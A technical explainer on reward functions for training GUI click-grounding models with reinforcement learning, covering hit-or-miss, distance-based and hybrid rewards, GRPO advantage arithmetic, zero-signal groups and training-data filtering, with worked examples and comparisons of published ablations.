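# Reward functions for training screen-click prediction with reinforcement learning: hit, distance, box-overlap and Gaussian rewards

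## How a reward trains a model to click

GUI grounding is the task of locating the element to act on in a screenshot, given an instruction. A GUI, or graphical user interface, is the set of windows, buttons and menus through which people use most software. Grounding matters mainly for AI agents that operate phones and computers for people, because an agent can plan a sensible next step and still fail by clicking in the wrong place.

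Many developers now train grounding models by reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, a short program gives it a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Designers disagree about how to compute the reward. The simplest rule gives 1 to any click inside the right element and 0 to every other click. Other rules grade a click by its distance from the element's centre, compare a predicted box with the correct one, or place a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve over the target. The choice affects what the model learns, occasionally in unintended ways, and understanding why requires some knowledge of the training arithmetic.

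### The task and its scoring

In a typical example from *SeeClick* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), the model receives a smartphone screenshot and a question asking where to click to view the new album of Jony J, a musician. The right answer is the text "click (0.49, 0.40)", meaning 49% of the way across the screen and 40% of the way down. The model writes these digits as it writes any other text. Some earlier systems divided the image into 1,000 bins and gave each bin its own vocabulary item, which Cheng and colleagues found unnecessary.

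Other models output a box instead of a point. The model trained in *GUI-G1* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2025) outputs four numbers for the coordinates of two opposite corners, and the centre of the box becomes the click.

Every test item comes with a target box, the annotated rectangle around the correct element. A prediction inside the box is a hit, and a model's accuracy is the share of test items it hits. Suppose the album's box runs from 0.40 to 0.58 across and from 0.37 to 0.43 down. A click at the centre, (0.49, 0.40), and a click near a corner, (0.41, 0.42), are equally good hits, while a click at (0.49, 0.45) is a miss because it falls slightly below the box. For models that output boxes, *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the centre of the predicted box is inside the target box. The grounding benchmarks that *Right Click, Wrong Box* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues,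 2026) reviews all work this way, with one annotated region per instruction.

Two benchmarks come up often. ScreenSpot-v2 has 1,272 instructions on ordinary mobile, desktop and web screens. It is a corrected version of the original ScreenSpot, and *OS-ATLAS* (2024) describes the corrections, which covered 144 items with faults such as ambiguous instructions or wrong boxes. ScreenSpot-Pro has 1,581 instructions on high-resolution screenshots, mostly from professional software such as AutoCAD and Photoshop. Experienced users of those programs labelled the screenshots.

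Li and colleagues report that the average target covers 0.07% of the screenshot's area in ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 2.01% in the original ScreenSpot. On a 3840 × 2160 monitor, those would be squares about 76 and 408 pixels wide. Yuan and colleagues report that leading open models already score 93 to 96% on ScreenSpot-v2. These scores are so close that noise can account for many of the reported differences.

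### Copying a label or earning a score

The older way to train a grounding model is supervised learning. Cheng and colleagues trained theirs on about a million examples by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the exact text of the label, usually the centre of the element. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) object in *GTA1* that any point inside the element would have worked, which supports using the hit reward.

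The loss also doesn't measure how far a wrong digit moves the click. If the next digit of the label is 4, the loss depends only on the probability that the model gave to 4, not on whether the remaining probability went to 3 or to 9. On the screen, a 3 can be a near miss while a 9 puts the click at the far edge.

Reinforcement learning dispenses with the label text. The model samples its own answer and a rule scores the result. *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards* (2023) sets out why almost any rule will serve. Training needs a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters so that the expected reward rises, and a standard identity supplies it:

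$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[R \cdot \nabla \log p(\text{answer})\big]$$

The derivative on the right is of the probability that the model assigned to its own answer, and this derivative can always be computed. The reward R is just a number that multiplies it, so the rule that sets R can jump from 0 to 1 at the edge of a box. The rule doesn't have to be a program, since a user's verdict would also work.

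According to the same paper, training from scratch is probably hopeless for the vision tasks it covers, because there are so many possible outputs and rewards are sparse. If a model never hits the target, the hit reward has nothing to reinforce. Zhou and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both start from Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a general vision-language model that can already place many clicks correctly.

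A rule used as a reward can be a bad one. In *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) count a bounding-box match among verifiable rewards, which a program computes from observable evidence. They consider such rewards easier to audit than human preference labels, but do not assume they are complete or impossible to game.

### One step of GRPO

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Yuan and colleagues call GRPO with a hit-or-miss reward the standard recipe for grounding models trained by reinforcement learning. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Older methods such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) instead train a second network to predict the reward, which takes more memory.

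A training step begins with the model answering the album question several times, with some randomness so that the answers differ. Each answer is called a rollout, and eight per instruction is common. Suppose two of the eight land inside the target box, at (0.47, 0.41) and (0.55, 0.38). The other six miss, one narrowly at (0.49, 0.45) and another by a wide margin at (0.90, 0.05). The hit reward gives each of the two hits a 1 and each of the six misses a 0.

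Next comes the advantage, which is the rollout's reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_n = \frac{r_n - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}$$

The mean here is 2/8 = 0.25. For rewards of 0 and 1, with k hits among G rollouts, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, as Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, spell out. With two hits among eight it is √12/8, or 0.433. Each hit therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each miss has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. (Code that divides by N − 1 when computing the standard deviation gets 0.463 instead, and advantages of +1.62 and −0.54.)

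The update then raises the probability of the two hits and lowers that of the six misses, in proportion to their advantages. In Yang and colleagues' version, training maximises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \min\big(\rho_n A_n,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_n,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_n\big)$$

where ρ is the rollout's probability under the model in its current state, divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. Clipping is a brake. Once a hit's probability has risen by the fraction ε, raising it further on the strength of the same batch brings no gain, and the same holds in reverse for a miss. The target box enters all this only through the eight rewards. Nothing in the update records where the box was, or that one of the misses nearly touched it.

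Many implementations add a KL penalty to keep the model close to where it began. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another, between the model in training and a frozen reference copy, usually the starting model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) includes the term in GRPO's standard loss, but Yang and colleagues leave it out. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), a critical study of GRPO on mathematics problems, gives the case for omitting it. A learned reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, so its rewards may become unreliable if the model in training moves far from them. A fixed rule doesn't have this limitation, and dropping the penalty avoids running the reference copy.

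That argument is sound when the rule measures exactly what the designer wants, but it is weaker when the rule is a proxy, as box overlap is for clicking. There is little direct evidence on grounding. Yuan and colleagues trained one set of models with the recipe from *GUI-Libra* (2026), which includes a light KL penalty (β = 0.001). On each of four test sets, these models scored on average within half a point of those trained with the plain hit reward. But the recipe also rescales negative advantages, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

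### Only differences within the group count

Subtracting the mean cancels any part of the reward that all the rollouts share. For example, the reward in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes 0.5 for an answer from which a program can extract a coordinate. If all eight answers earn the 0.5, their advantages are the same as they would be without it.

If all eight clicks earn the same total reward, the advantage formula gives 0/0. Implementations commonly add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage zero. The model learns nothing from such a group, called a zero-signal group. Under the hit reward, eight hits form a zero-signal group, and so do eight misses, even when some of them came close to the target. *SCA* (2026) aims to recover the spatial information wasted when all eight clicks miss.

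Bay and Yearick give the chance of a zero-signal group, in which every attempt hits or every attempt misses, as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the model's probability of hitting and G is the group size. With groups of eight, that chance is under 1% at p = 0.5, 10% at p = 0.25, and 66% at p = 0.05 or p = 0.95. Training on tiny targets on professional screens or on big, easy buttons can therefore use computation while teaching the model little.

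Before training, Yuan and colleagues removed every item on which the starting model hit the target in all eight attempts, which reduced their training set from 1,745 items to 1,589. They say these items provide no gradient under any reward. That is true of the rewards they compared, which all give the same score everywhere inside the box. A reward that rises towards the centre could still score the eight hits differently and so provide a gradient.

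### The reward's scale disappears

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages independent of the reward's scale. If a hit were worth 10 instead of 1, the mean and standard deviation would both be ten times as large, and the advantages would still be +1.73 and −0.58.

The same mechanism amplifies small differences. Suppose a dense reward, one that varies continuously with the prediction, gives six rollouts 0.50 and two rollouts 0.51. The advantages are again −0.58 and +1.73. The 0.01 gap, which might come from a click two pixels nearer the centre, affects the model's update as strongly as the gap between a hit and a miss did.

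What the division leaves is the pattern of the scores. For the hit reward with eight rollouts, the arithmetic runs as follows.

| Hits out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantage of a hit | Advantage of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | none present |

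A lone hit gets a much stronger push than a hit in an evenly split group. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, concludes that GRPO pushes hardest on questions where almost all rollouts get the same result. That is true for the single odd rollout, but the other seven in a group of eight get a push of only 0.38 each. Bay and Yearick prove that the update from a whole group equals the standard deviation of its rewards times the contrast between its correct and incorrect answers. For a given contrast, an even split therefore produces the largest update, and a group with one hit in eight produces about two thirds as much.

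Without the division, the one-in-eight group would produce only 44% as much. Dividing therefore shifts weight towards very easy and very hard questions, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* describes as a bias. Its proposed variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division. The reward's scale then matters again, because doubling every reward doubles the advantages. For grounding, Zhou and colleagues instead want hard items to weigh more, so they multiply each instruction's loss by a factor that grows as the target shrinks.

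### What the designer has to decide

The form of the model's output limits which rewards are possible. If the model predicts a point, the reward can depend on whether the point lands inside the target or on how far it is from the target's centre. An overlap reward requires the model to predict a box. *BiGrounder* (2026) uses a hit reward when the answer is a point and a separate box-based reward when it is a region.

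A reward can also be sparse, taking only a few values, or dense, taking many. *GUI-G²* (2025) argues for dense rewards because a binary reward gives no guidance after a near miss, whereas its Gaussian scores vary smoothly across the screen. The *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of GUI agents, reports that dense rewards performed about as well as a hit reward in its experiments. The developers kept the hit reward because it was simpler.

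Most recipes also add other terms to the reward, commonly one for answering in the required syntax. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* sums a hit term, a closeness term and half a point for a readable coordinate. GRPO divides the total by its standard deviation within a group of answers to the same prompt, so each term's influence depends on how much it varies within that group. A term with a small weight can dominate when each of the other terms is the same for every answer.

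Training is designed to raise the reward, which tends to rise whether or not the clicks improve, so the last decision is what else to monitor. Zhou and colleagues tracked the size of the predicted boxes and found that it shrank under a hit reward and grew under an overlap reward.

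## Rewarding any click inside the target

The hit reward applies the benchmarks' own test during training. For a predicted click (x, y) and a target box running from x_min to x_max across and from y_min to y_max down, it is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_{\min} \le x \le x_{\max} \text{ and } y_{\min} \le y \le y_{\max} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A click exactly on the edge counts as inside. The rule has no distance scale or threshold to tune, which is much of its appeal.

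Lu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *UI-R1*, used it in March 2025 as one of three terms, alongside a point for choosing the right type of action and a format reward. Reinforcement learning on images at the time mostly scored predicted boxes by intersection over union (IoU), the shared area of two boxes divided by the area they cover together. Lu and colleagues preferred a point because an agent has to click in the right place and has no need to outline the element. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on only 136 mobile tasks, and its accuracy on web icons in the original ScreenSpot rose from 43.2% to 73.3%. (Their click examples came from ScreenSpot's mobile portion, so the web and desktop scores are the fairer test.)

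A month later, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-R1*, added a reward term for typed text and kept the same click rule. Their 3-billion-parameter model scored 25.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 13.8% for the same starting model after supervised training on the same 3,000 examples. This is evidence that reinforcement learning works better than supervised training, but it doesn't show whether the hit reward is better than other rewards.

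*GTA1* then removed the other terms. Its model outputs only a pair of coordinates and is rewarded only for a hit. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *POINTS-GUI-G*, adopted the same formula for a model from WeChat's AI group. The *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from a team at Ant Group, gives the grounding reward as a weighted sum of a format term and what it calls the "commonly used point-in-box reward". The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes its reinforcement learning as following the earlier model's. In November 2026 *BiGrounder* still used the plain hit reward for pointing tasks. When its model must also name the action, the right action type earns 0.1, and a hit earns another 0.9 only if the type is right.

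ScreenSpot-Pro scores for models trained with a hit-or-miss reward rose from 17.8% for UI-R1 to 59.9% for POINTS-GUI-G and 69.6% for UI-Venus-1.5. The starting models, their sizes and the training data also changed, so the improvement can't be credited to the reward. But the scores are good evidence that this reward doesn't prevent a model from becoming accurate on small targets.

### Why every point inside should count equally

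Yang and colleagues object to centre labels because a button responds the same way wherever the user presses it, yet supervised training counts only one point as correct. *GUI-Shift* (2025) gives the same reason for its hit reward, though its prompt describes the coordinate as the element's centre.

In the album example from *SeeClick*, the target box runs from 0.40 to 0.58 across and from 0.37 to 0.43 down, so it contains 19 × 7 = 133 possible answers at two decimal places. The supervised label is one of them, and raising its probability lowers the combined probability of the other 132. The hit reward is 1 for all 133 answers.

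At least on the web, a click anywhere inside an element's box nearly always works. Yuan and colleagues tested this on Gitea, a code-hosting application, by clicking a three-by-three grid of points within each box. Only 2.6% of the working targets had a dead area covering at least a tenth of the box.

Rewarding any hit still favours the centre while the model's clicks scatter, because aiming there produces more hits. Suppose the clicks on a button 40 pixels wide scatter horizontally around the aiming point with a standard deviation of 10 pixels. Aiming at the centre hits 95% of the time, while aiming 5 pixels inside one edge hits only 69% of the time. This preference for the centre fades as the scatter shrinks. A reward for closeness keeps favouring the centre even then, and within a group of eight hits it gives some correct clicks a negative advantage. Yang and colleagues' objection applies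 to that case as well.

### A fixed radius in place of the box

One variant ignores the element's shape and gives a reward of 1 to any click within k pixels of its centre. Kang, Lei and colleagues (2025) call this Distance@k in *GuirlVG*. They chose k = 80 because it gave the best results, but it still performed slightly worse than the hit reward.

A single radius can't suit elements of different sizes. An 80-pixel radius makes a circle of about 20,100 square pixels, which compares with three targets as follows.

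| Target | Share of the circle that lies on the target | Share of the target that earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Icon, 32 × 32 pixels | 5% | 100% |
| Average ScreenSpot-Pro target on a 3840 × 2160 monitor, 76 × 76 pixels | 29% | 100% |
| Panel, 800 × 600 pixels | 100% | 4% |

For the icon, 95% of the rewarded area lies outside the target, and a click on the neighbouring icon may well earn the full reward. For the panel, nearly every correct click earns no reward. A radius of 16 pixels would suit the icon but would reward clicks in less than 0.2% of the panel.

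The radius makes more sense when there is no box to use. *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026) trains on screenshots without annotations, taking the model's own most confident prediction as the label. That label is a point with no known extent, so the method rewards answers within a threshold distance τ of it. It measures this distance after dividing the horizontal coordinate by the screen's width and the vertical coordinate by its height, so the rewarded region grows with the screen but not with the element. The region is also an ellipse on most monitors. At 3840 × 2160, a τ of 0.02 would allow 77 pixels sideways and 43 up or down.

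### Near misses and groups without a hit

The main objection to the hit reward is that it treats all misses alike. Hu and colleagues call it a fundamental limitation that a click one pixel outside the box gets the same score as one entirely off the screen. They add that the gradient vanishes for all but the most accurate samples.

When a group contains both hits and misses, the update can still move the model towards the right part of the screen, even though the reward doesn't measure distance. In the album example, the near miss at (0.49, 0.45) and the wild click at (0.90, 0.05) both have an advantage of −0.58. But the model writes coordinates digit by digit, and the near miss has the same first decimal digits as one of the hits, (0.47, 0.41). Those digits get +1.73 from the hit and −0.58 from the near miss, so on balance their probability goes up. The wild click shares no first decimal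 digits with either hit.

The objection holds in full when all eight clicks miss, which makes a zero-signal group. If each click has a 2% chance of hitting, all eight miss with probability 0.98⁸, or about 85%, so only about 15% of groups contain a hit. In a batch of 64 such instructions, about ten would contribute to the update.

A short training run also gives such an item few chances to produce a hit. Yuan and colleagues sampled eight clicks per item in each of two passes over their data. At a constant hit rate of 2%, those 16 clicks would have a 28% chance of including at least one hit. The difficulty is that hits are rare, since a hit that does occur is usually the only one in its group and so is strongly reinforced.

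Very easy items fail in the same way. At a hit rate of 98%, all eight clicks hit, and so earn the same reward, 85% of the time. *WinDOM* (2026) gives this as a reason to use a reward that peaks at the centre. The failure matters less here than at a hit rate of 2%, because the model has almost nothing left to learn about hitting the target.

Sampling more answers per instruction helps, at a price. The table gives the share of zero-signal groups for three group sizes.

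| Hit rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 32 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% or 98% | 85% | 72% | 52% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Doubling the group size more than halves the share of groups without a hit for items with a 10% hit rate, but at 2%, even quadrupling it leaves half the groups without one. The experimental evidence on group size is thin. Zhao and colleagues found that eight rollouts balanced effectiveness and efficiency best. Kang and colleagues report that going from six to eight lowered accuracy on ScreenSpot from 87.4% to 83.9%. This arithmetic gives no reason to expect that drop, which could be noise because they give only one score per setting.

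*SCA* keeps the hit reward except in groups where every click misses. In those groups, it ranks the clicks by distance to the target and gives the closer ones a positive advantage, scaled down so that these groups have less influence than ordinary ones. The trained model averaged 26.1% across the categories of ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 25.2% for GUI-R1's published scores. The method also adjusts the advantages in mixed groups, and the experiments don't test the two changes separately, so the value of ranking the misses remains unclear.

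### Filtering the items instead of changing the reward

Developers usually respond by keeping the reward and choosing the training items more carefully. Before training, they sample several answers per item, calculate the fraction that hit the target (the item's pass rate), and discard items likely to produce zero-signal groups.

Papers differ on whether to remove only the easiest training items or the hardest ones too. Yuan and colleagues removed only the items their model always hit. Luo and colleagues sampled ten answers per item and removed the items where none or all were correct. This left about 140,000 single-step items and 1,500 harder ones, from pools of roughly 14 million and 30,000. Zhao and colleagues sampled eight answers per item and kept items with pass rates between 0% and 75%, to "mitigate zero-gradient issues". Lu and colleagues kept only items that the starting model got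 wrong.

These policies conflict less than they appear to, because a model that misses a target on one attempt may hit it on another. An item with a true hit rate of 50% fails a single attempt half the time, and would make excellent training material.

The same reasoning applies to items with no hits in eight attempts. Zhao and colleagues' range appears to include them, though "between 0% and 75%" could also mean that the range starts just above zero. An item with a true hit rate of 10% produces no hits in eight attempts 43% of the time. In later training, 57% of its groups would contain at least one hit. Zero hits out of eight is compatible with a true rate as high as 31%, at the 95% confidence level. The hit rate may also rise during training as the model improves on related items. Zhao and colleagues increase the difficulty of their training data gradually, which gives the model more time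 to improve enough to hit the hard items.

Some of these items will contribute nothing, however long they stay in the training set. Hu and colleagues describe a "confidence trap", in which a model is so sure of a wrong element that it never samples the right one. A wrong target box can have the same effect, because correct clicks then land outside it. Under the hit reward such items mostly waste computation, so a developer with limited compute has good reason to drop every item with a 0% hit rate.

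The cut at 75% is easier to justify. An item with a 75% hit rate produces a group with no training signal 10% of the time. At the next possible score, seven hits out of eight, this rises to 34%.

Filtering by pass rate can fail in two ways. First, the pass rate depends on the model that produced the answers. Luo and colleagues sampled answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, then trained both that model and a 3-billion-parameter one, for which some of the remaining items may have been too hard. Second, pass rates change during training. An item that starts at 70% may reach 98% halfway through, and a filter applied only at the start will not remove it.

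Filtering doesn't help a model that misses nearly everything, because few items would be left to train on. The UI-Venus-1.5 team attributes sparse rewards to starting models with too little knowledge of interfaces. It trained its model on 10 billion tokens of interface data, about a quarter of it for grounding, before any reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues started with a model that had little grounding ability and also ran a supervised stage first.

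### When to start with it, and what to log

The hit reward is the natural first choice when the model outputs a point, the target boxes are reliable, the final test counts hits, and the starting model sometimes hits the target on a fair share of the training items. It is a poor first choice for a weak model and tiny targets. The *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* uses the hit reward for grounding, but for multi-step navigation it describes a coordinate reward with several levels of tolerance, meant to make optimisation easier.

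The share of zero-signal groups is the metric to monitor, because the average reward can be the same whether that share is low or high. If every item has a hit rate of 50%, the average reward is 0.5 and fewer than 1% of groups are zero-signal. If half the items have a hit rate of 2% and half have 98%, the average is still 0.5, but 85% of groups provide no training signal.

The share of zero-signal groups should be computed from the hit term alone. Suppose all eight clicks in a group miss and one answer also has broken syntax. If the total reward includes a format term, the seven well-formed misses each get an advantage of +0.38 and the malformed one gets −2.65. The group no longer looks zero-signal, but the update contains no information about where to click.

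Logging all-hit and all-miss groups separately also helps, because they call for different remedies. A growing share of all-hit groups means the data has become too easy and the model needs harder items. A large share of all-miss groups that doesn't fall during training means the hit reward is giving the model too little signal to learn from. In that case, the developer can add supervised training, sample larger groups, or try a reward that distinguishes between misses.

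## Rewarding closeness to the centre

A distance reward gives a click a higher score the nearer it lands to the centre of the target box. Eight misses at different distances therefore receive different rewards, and the group still produces an update where the hit reward would give no signal. To measure how common such groups could be, Zeng, Li and colleagues sampled 32 answers per instruction from Qwen2.5-VL-7B in *FDC-Ground*. On 22% of the instructions, none of the 32 was a hit.

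An early formula comes from *Enhancing Visual Grounding for GUI Agents via Self-Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which presents a model called SE-GUI. Let d be the distance from the click to the centre of the target, and D the distance from that centre to the farthest corner of the screenshot. The reward is

$$r = \left(1 - \frac{d}{D}\right)^2$$

This reward is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at the farthest corner. The formula doesn't include the edge of the box, so a click just outside the target gets almost as much reward as one just inside. Other designs differ mainly in how steeply the reward falls and whether they treat clicks inside and outside the box differently.

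### Slopes with and without an edge

Hu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LPO*, use a straight line and multiply it by a second factor:

$$r = \frac{H}{H_{\max}} \times \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{d}{1000}\right)$$

Each screenshot is first resized so that its longer side is 1,000 pixels. H is the information entropy of the small window containing the click, and H_max is the highest such value on the screen. Entropy measures how varied the pixels are, so it is high for text and icons and almost zero for blank areas. The assumption is that people mostly click where there is something to see. A click outside the box earns as much as a click inside it at the same distance and entropy.

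Multiplying the two factors can give a distant click a higher reward than a perfect one. If a plain button has 0.3 of the maximum entropy, a click on its exact centre earns 0.30, while a click 500 pixels away on dense text, at 0.9 of the maximum, earns 0.45. The blank interior of a search field has an entropy near zero, so even a perfect click there earns almost nothing. Hu, Xia and colleagues acknowledge that pixel entropy may give too much weight to busy areas that aren't interactive.

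Luo, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *NaviMaster*, train one model both to operate apps and to navigate rooms. For a click d pixels from a labelled point, their reward is 1 − d/200 up to 200 pixels and 0 beyond that. It doesn't use a box. A group whose clicks all land more than 200 pixels away is therefore still zero-signal, at least in the location term.

Zeng and colleagues combine a steeper curve with a bonus for hits:

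$$r = \left(1 - \frac{d}{D}\right)e^{-0.004\,d} + \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{for a hit} \\ 0 & \text{for a miss} \end{cases}$$

Here D is the diagonal of the screenshot. The exponential halves about every 173 pixels, so the reward is substantial for a near miss and very small for a distant one.

Lian, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *UI-AGILE*, pay nothing outside the box. Inside it, the reward is

$$r = 1 + e^{-4m^2}, \qquad m = \max\left(\frac{|x - c_x|}{w/2},\ \frac{|y - c_y|}{h/2}\right)$$

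where (c_x, c_y) is the centre of the box and w and h are its width and height. The quantity m is a Chebyshev distance, meaning the larger of the horizontal and vertical offsets. Each offset is a fraction of the box's half-size, so m is 0 at the centre and 1 anywhere on the edge. The reward runs from 2 at the centre to 1.02 at the edge, whatever the size of the element. In the album example, the hits at (0.47, 0.41) and (0.55, 0.38) earn 1.64 and 1.17, and their advantages are +2.08 and +1.32. Under the hit reward, both were +1.73.

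The reverse arrangement appears in Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, as a baseline in a study of which parts of an image a model relies on. Their reward is flat inside the box and slopes outside it. For a correctly formatted click, the total is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for a hit} \\ 0.4 - 0.6\,\min\left(\dfrac{b}{354},\ 1\right) & \text{for a miss} \end{cases}$$

where b is the distance to the nearest point of the box, with both screen coordinates scaled to run from 0 to 1,000. A narrow miss earns almost 0.4, and a miss by more than a quarter of the diagonal earns −0.2.

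The table compares the six rewards on a screenshot of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels. The target is an 80-pixel square centred at (200, 400), and the clicks lie on a horizontal line to the right of its centre.

| Reward | Centre | 30 px away (hit) | 50 px away (miss) | 150 px away (miss) | 600 px away (miss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE-GUI | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| LPO, distance factor only | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
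| NaviMaster | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| FDC-Ground | 1.50 | 1.37 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| UI-AGILE | 2.00 | 1.11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hybrid from *Where Not to Learn* | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.21 | −0.20 |

GRPO rescales the rewards, so the size of the drop at the edge of the box relative to the other gaps in the group matters more than the absolute values. Under SE-GUI's formula, the reward drops by 0.04 at the edge, while the gap between a near miss and a click far from the box is 0.74.

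### Misses that earn more than hits

Suppose a group on this target has three hits 30 pixels from the centre, four near misses at 50 pixels and one wild click at 600. Under SE-GUI's formula, the wild click lowers the mean reward so much that the other seven clicks are all above average. The hits have an advantage of +0.46, the near misses +0.31 and the wild click −2.64, so training reinforces each near miss about two thirds as strongly as each hit. With FDC-Ground's hit bonus, the advantages are +1.08, −0.30 and −2.04, so training makes the near misses less likely, as it should.

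The bonus doesn't always prevent the problem. Zeng and colleagues found that many misses still had positive advantages under their reward, so they added a filter. When a group contains both hits and misses, the filter removes hits with negative advantages and misses with positive ones, and training uses the few remaining answers whose advantages are largest in absolute value. When every click misses, the filter is off and the nearest misses can still gain probability, which is sensible because such groups are the reason for having a distance reward.

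Wide elements cause a different failure. A search bar might be 600 pixels wide and 40 high on a 1920 × 1080 screen. A click 250 pixels along the bar from its centre is a hit. A click directly above the centre and 10 pixels beyond the bar's top edge is a miss, but it is only 30 pixels from the centre. (The SE-GUI row takes D as 2,000 pixels.)

| Reward | Hit, 250 px along the bar | Miss, 10 px above the top edge |
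|---|---|---|
| SE-GUI | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| LPO, distance factor only | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| NaviMaster | 0 | 0.85 |
| FDC-Ground | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| UI-AGILE | 1.06 | 0 |
| Hybrid from *Where Not to Learn* | 1.00 | 0.38 |

Four of the six give the miss a higher reward, and FDC-Ground does so despite its bonus of 0.5. UI-AGILE avoids the problem by measuring distance in units of the box's size and giving no reward outside it. The hybrid avoids it by measuring distance from the edge of the box, and only for misses. A developer who wants the reward to fall with distance outside the box should probably measure from the edge too, because distance from the centre partly reflects the element's shape.

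Even a well-measured distance captures only one kind of error. A nearer miss is a better answer when the model has found the right icon but misplaced the click. A click on the neighbouring icon would trigger the wrong command, but if it landed 40 pixels from the target's centre, it would still earn 0.96 under SE-GUI's formula with D = 2,000.

### Does the reward survive a change of resolution?

Zeng and colleagues chose the exponential because they wanted a reward that is consistent across screen sizes. In their example, a click lands 300 pixels from the centre. Increasing the maximum distance from 1,000 to 3,000 pixels raises the reward for that click from 0.49 to 0.81 under SE-GUI's formula, but only from 0.21 to 0.27 under theirs.

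This makes FDC-Ground's reward consistent for a given pixel distance, but not for the same mistake at different resolutions. If a screenshot's resolution doubles and the click stays at the same place in the picture, every distance doubles, including D, so SE-GUI's reward stays the same. For a click that was 150 pixels away when D was 1,000, FDC-Ground's reward falls from 0.47 to 0.26. Which behaviour is better depends on whether the larger screenshot shows the same interface in finer detail or a bigger workspace with more elements.

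GRPO also removes much of the problem that the exponential is meant to solve. All the answers in a group refer to the same screenshot, so they share the same D. When d is much smaller than D, SE-GUI's reward is roughly 1 − 2d/D. A larger D shrinks the differences between the clicks' rewards, but GRPO restores them when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Resolution matters more once the reward includes a fixed hit bonus, because a larger D then makes differences in closeness count for less relative to the bonus.

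NaviMaster compares fixed and relative distances directly. Replacing its 200-pixel limit with one of 140 units on a scale from 0 to 1,000 lowered accuracy on AndroidControl, a benchmark of phone tasks, from 55.9% to 53.6% when the model received only the overall goal. NaviMaster objects to a relative limit because it accepts larger pixel errors on larger images. The exact pixel limit mattered little between 100 and 300 pixels, where accuracy stayed between 55.1% and 55.9%. NaviMaster also defends 200 pixels on the grounds that a circle of that radius covers about 14% of a 1280 × 720 image, which matches the benchmark's 14% tolerance. This argument is weaker than the accuracy result because the tolerance is a distance, not an area.

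### What the ablations measured

The largest reported gain for a distance reward comes from Zeng and colleagues, who replaced the reward in their method to see how much it contributed. On the original ScreenSpot, their model scored 74.4% with a hit reward, 85.5% with SE-GUI's squared reward and 85.9% with their own reward. Filtering the answers raised the score with their own reward to 88.1%.

The 11-point gain is a doubtful measure of the reward's effect, because something probably went wrong in the baseline run, which used the hit reward. Zeng and colleagues list the untrained 7-billion-parameter model at 84.7%, and the scores suggest that they used this model in the ablation. If so, training with the hit reward lowered its score by 10 points, whereas the developers in the previous section improved their models with that reward. The two distance rewards differ by 0.4 points, or about five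 test items, which is too few to choose between them.

SE-GUI's overall accuracy doesn't isolate the effect of its reward either. Zeng and colleagues list the model at 88.2% on ScreenSpot, but *SE-GUI* combines continuous feedback with carefully selected training data and also uses the model's own attention maps to guide further training.

Hu, Xia and colleagues ran their ablation on Multimodal Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites. Its three test sets measure how well a model handles new tasks, new websites and new subject areas. The figures are percentages of steps the model got right.

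| Reward | New tasks | New websites | New subject areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy and distance | 49.5 | 46.4 | 49.6 |
| Entropy only | 42.3 | 40.9 | 45.6 |
| Distance only | 46.4 | 44.1 | 47.6 |
| GUI-R1's reward | 46.6 | 43.5 | 47.9 |

Removing the distance reward hurts performance more than removing the entropy reward. But GUI-R1's reward, which scores clicks as hits or misses, does about as well as distance alone. This comparison is imperfect because GUI-R1's reward also scores typed text, but it gives little reason to think that rewarding closeness alone improves on the hit reward. On ScreenSpot-v2, the full LPO reward raised accuracy from 89.5% to 90.5%, or about 13 more correct items.

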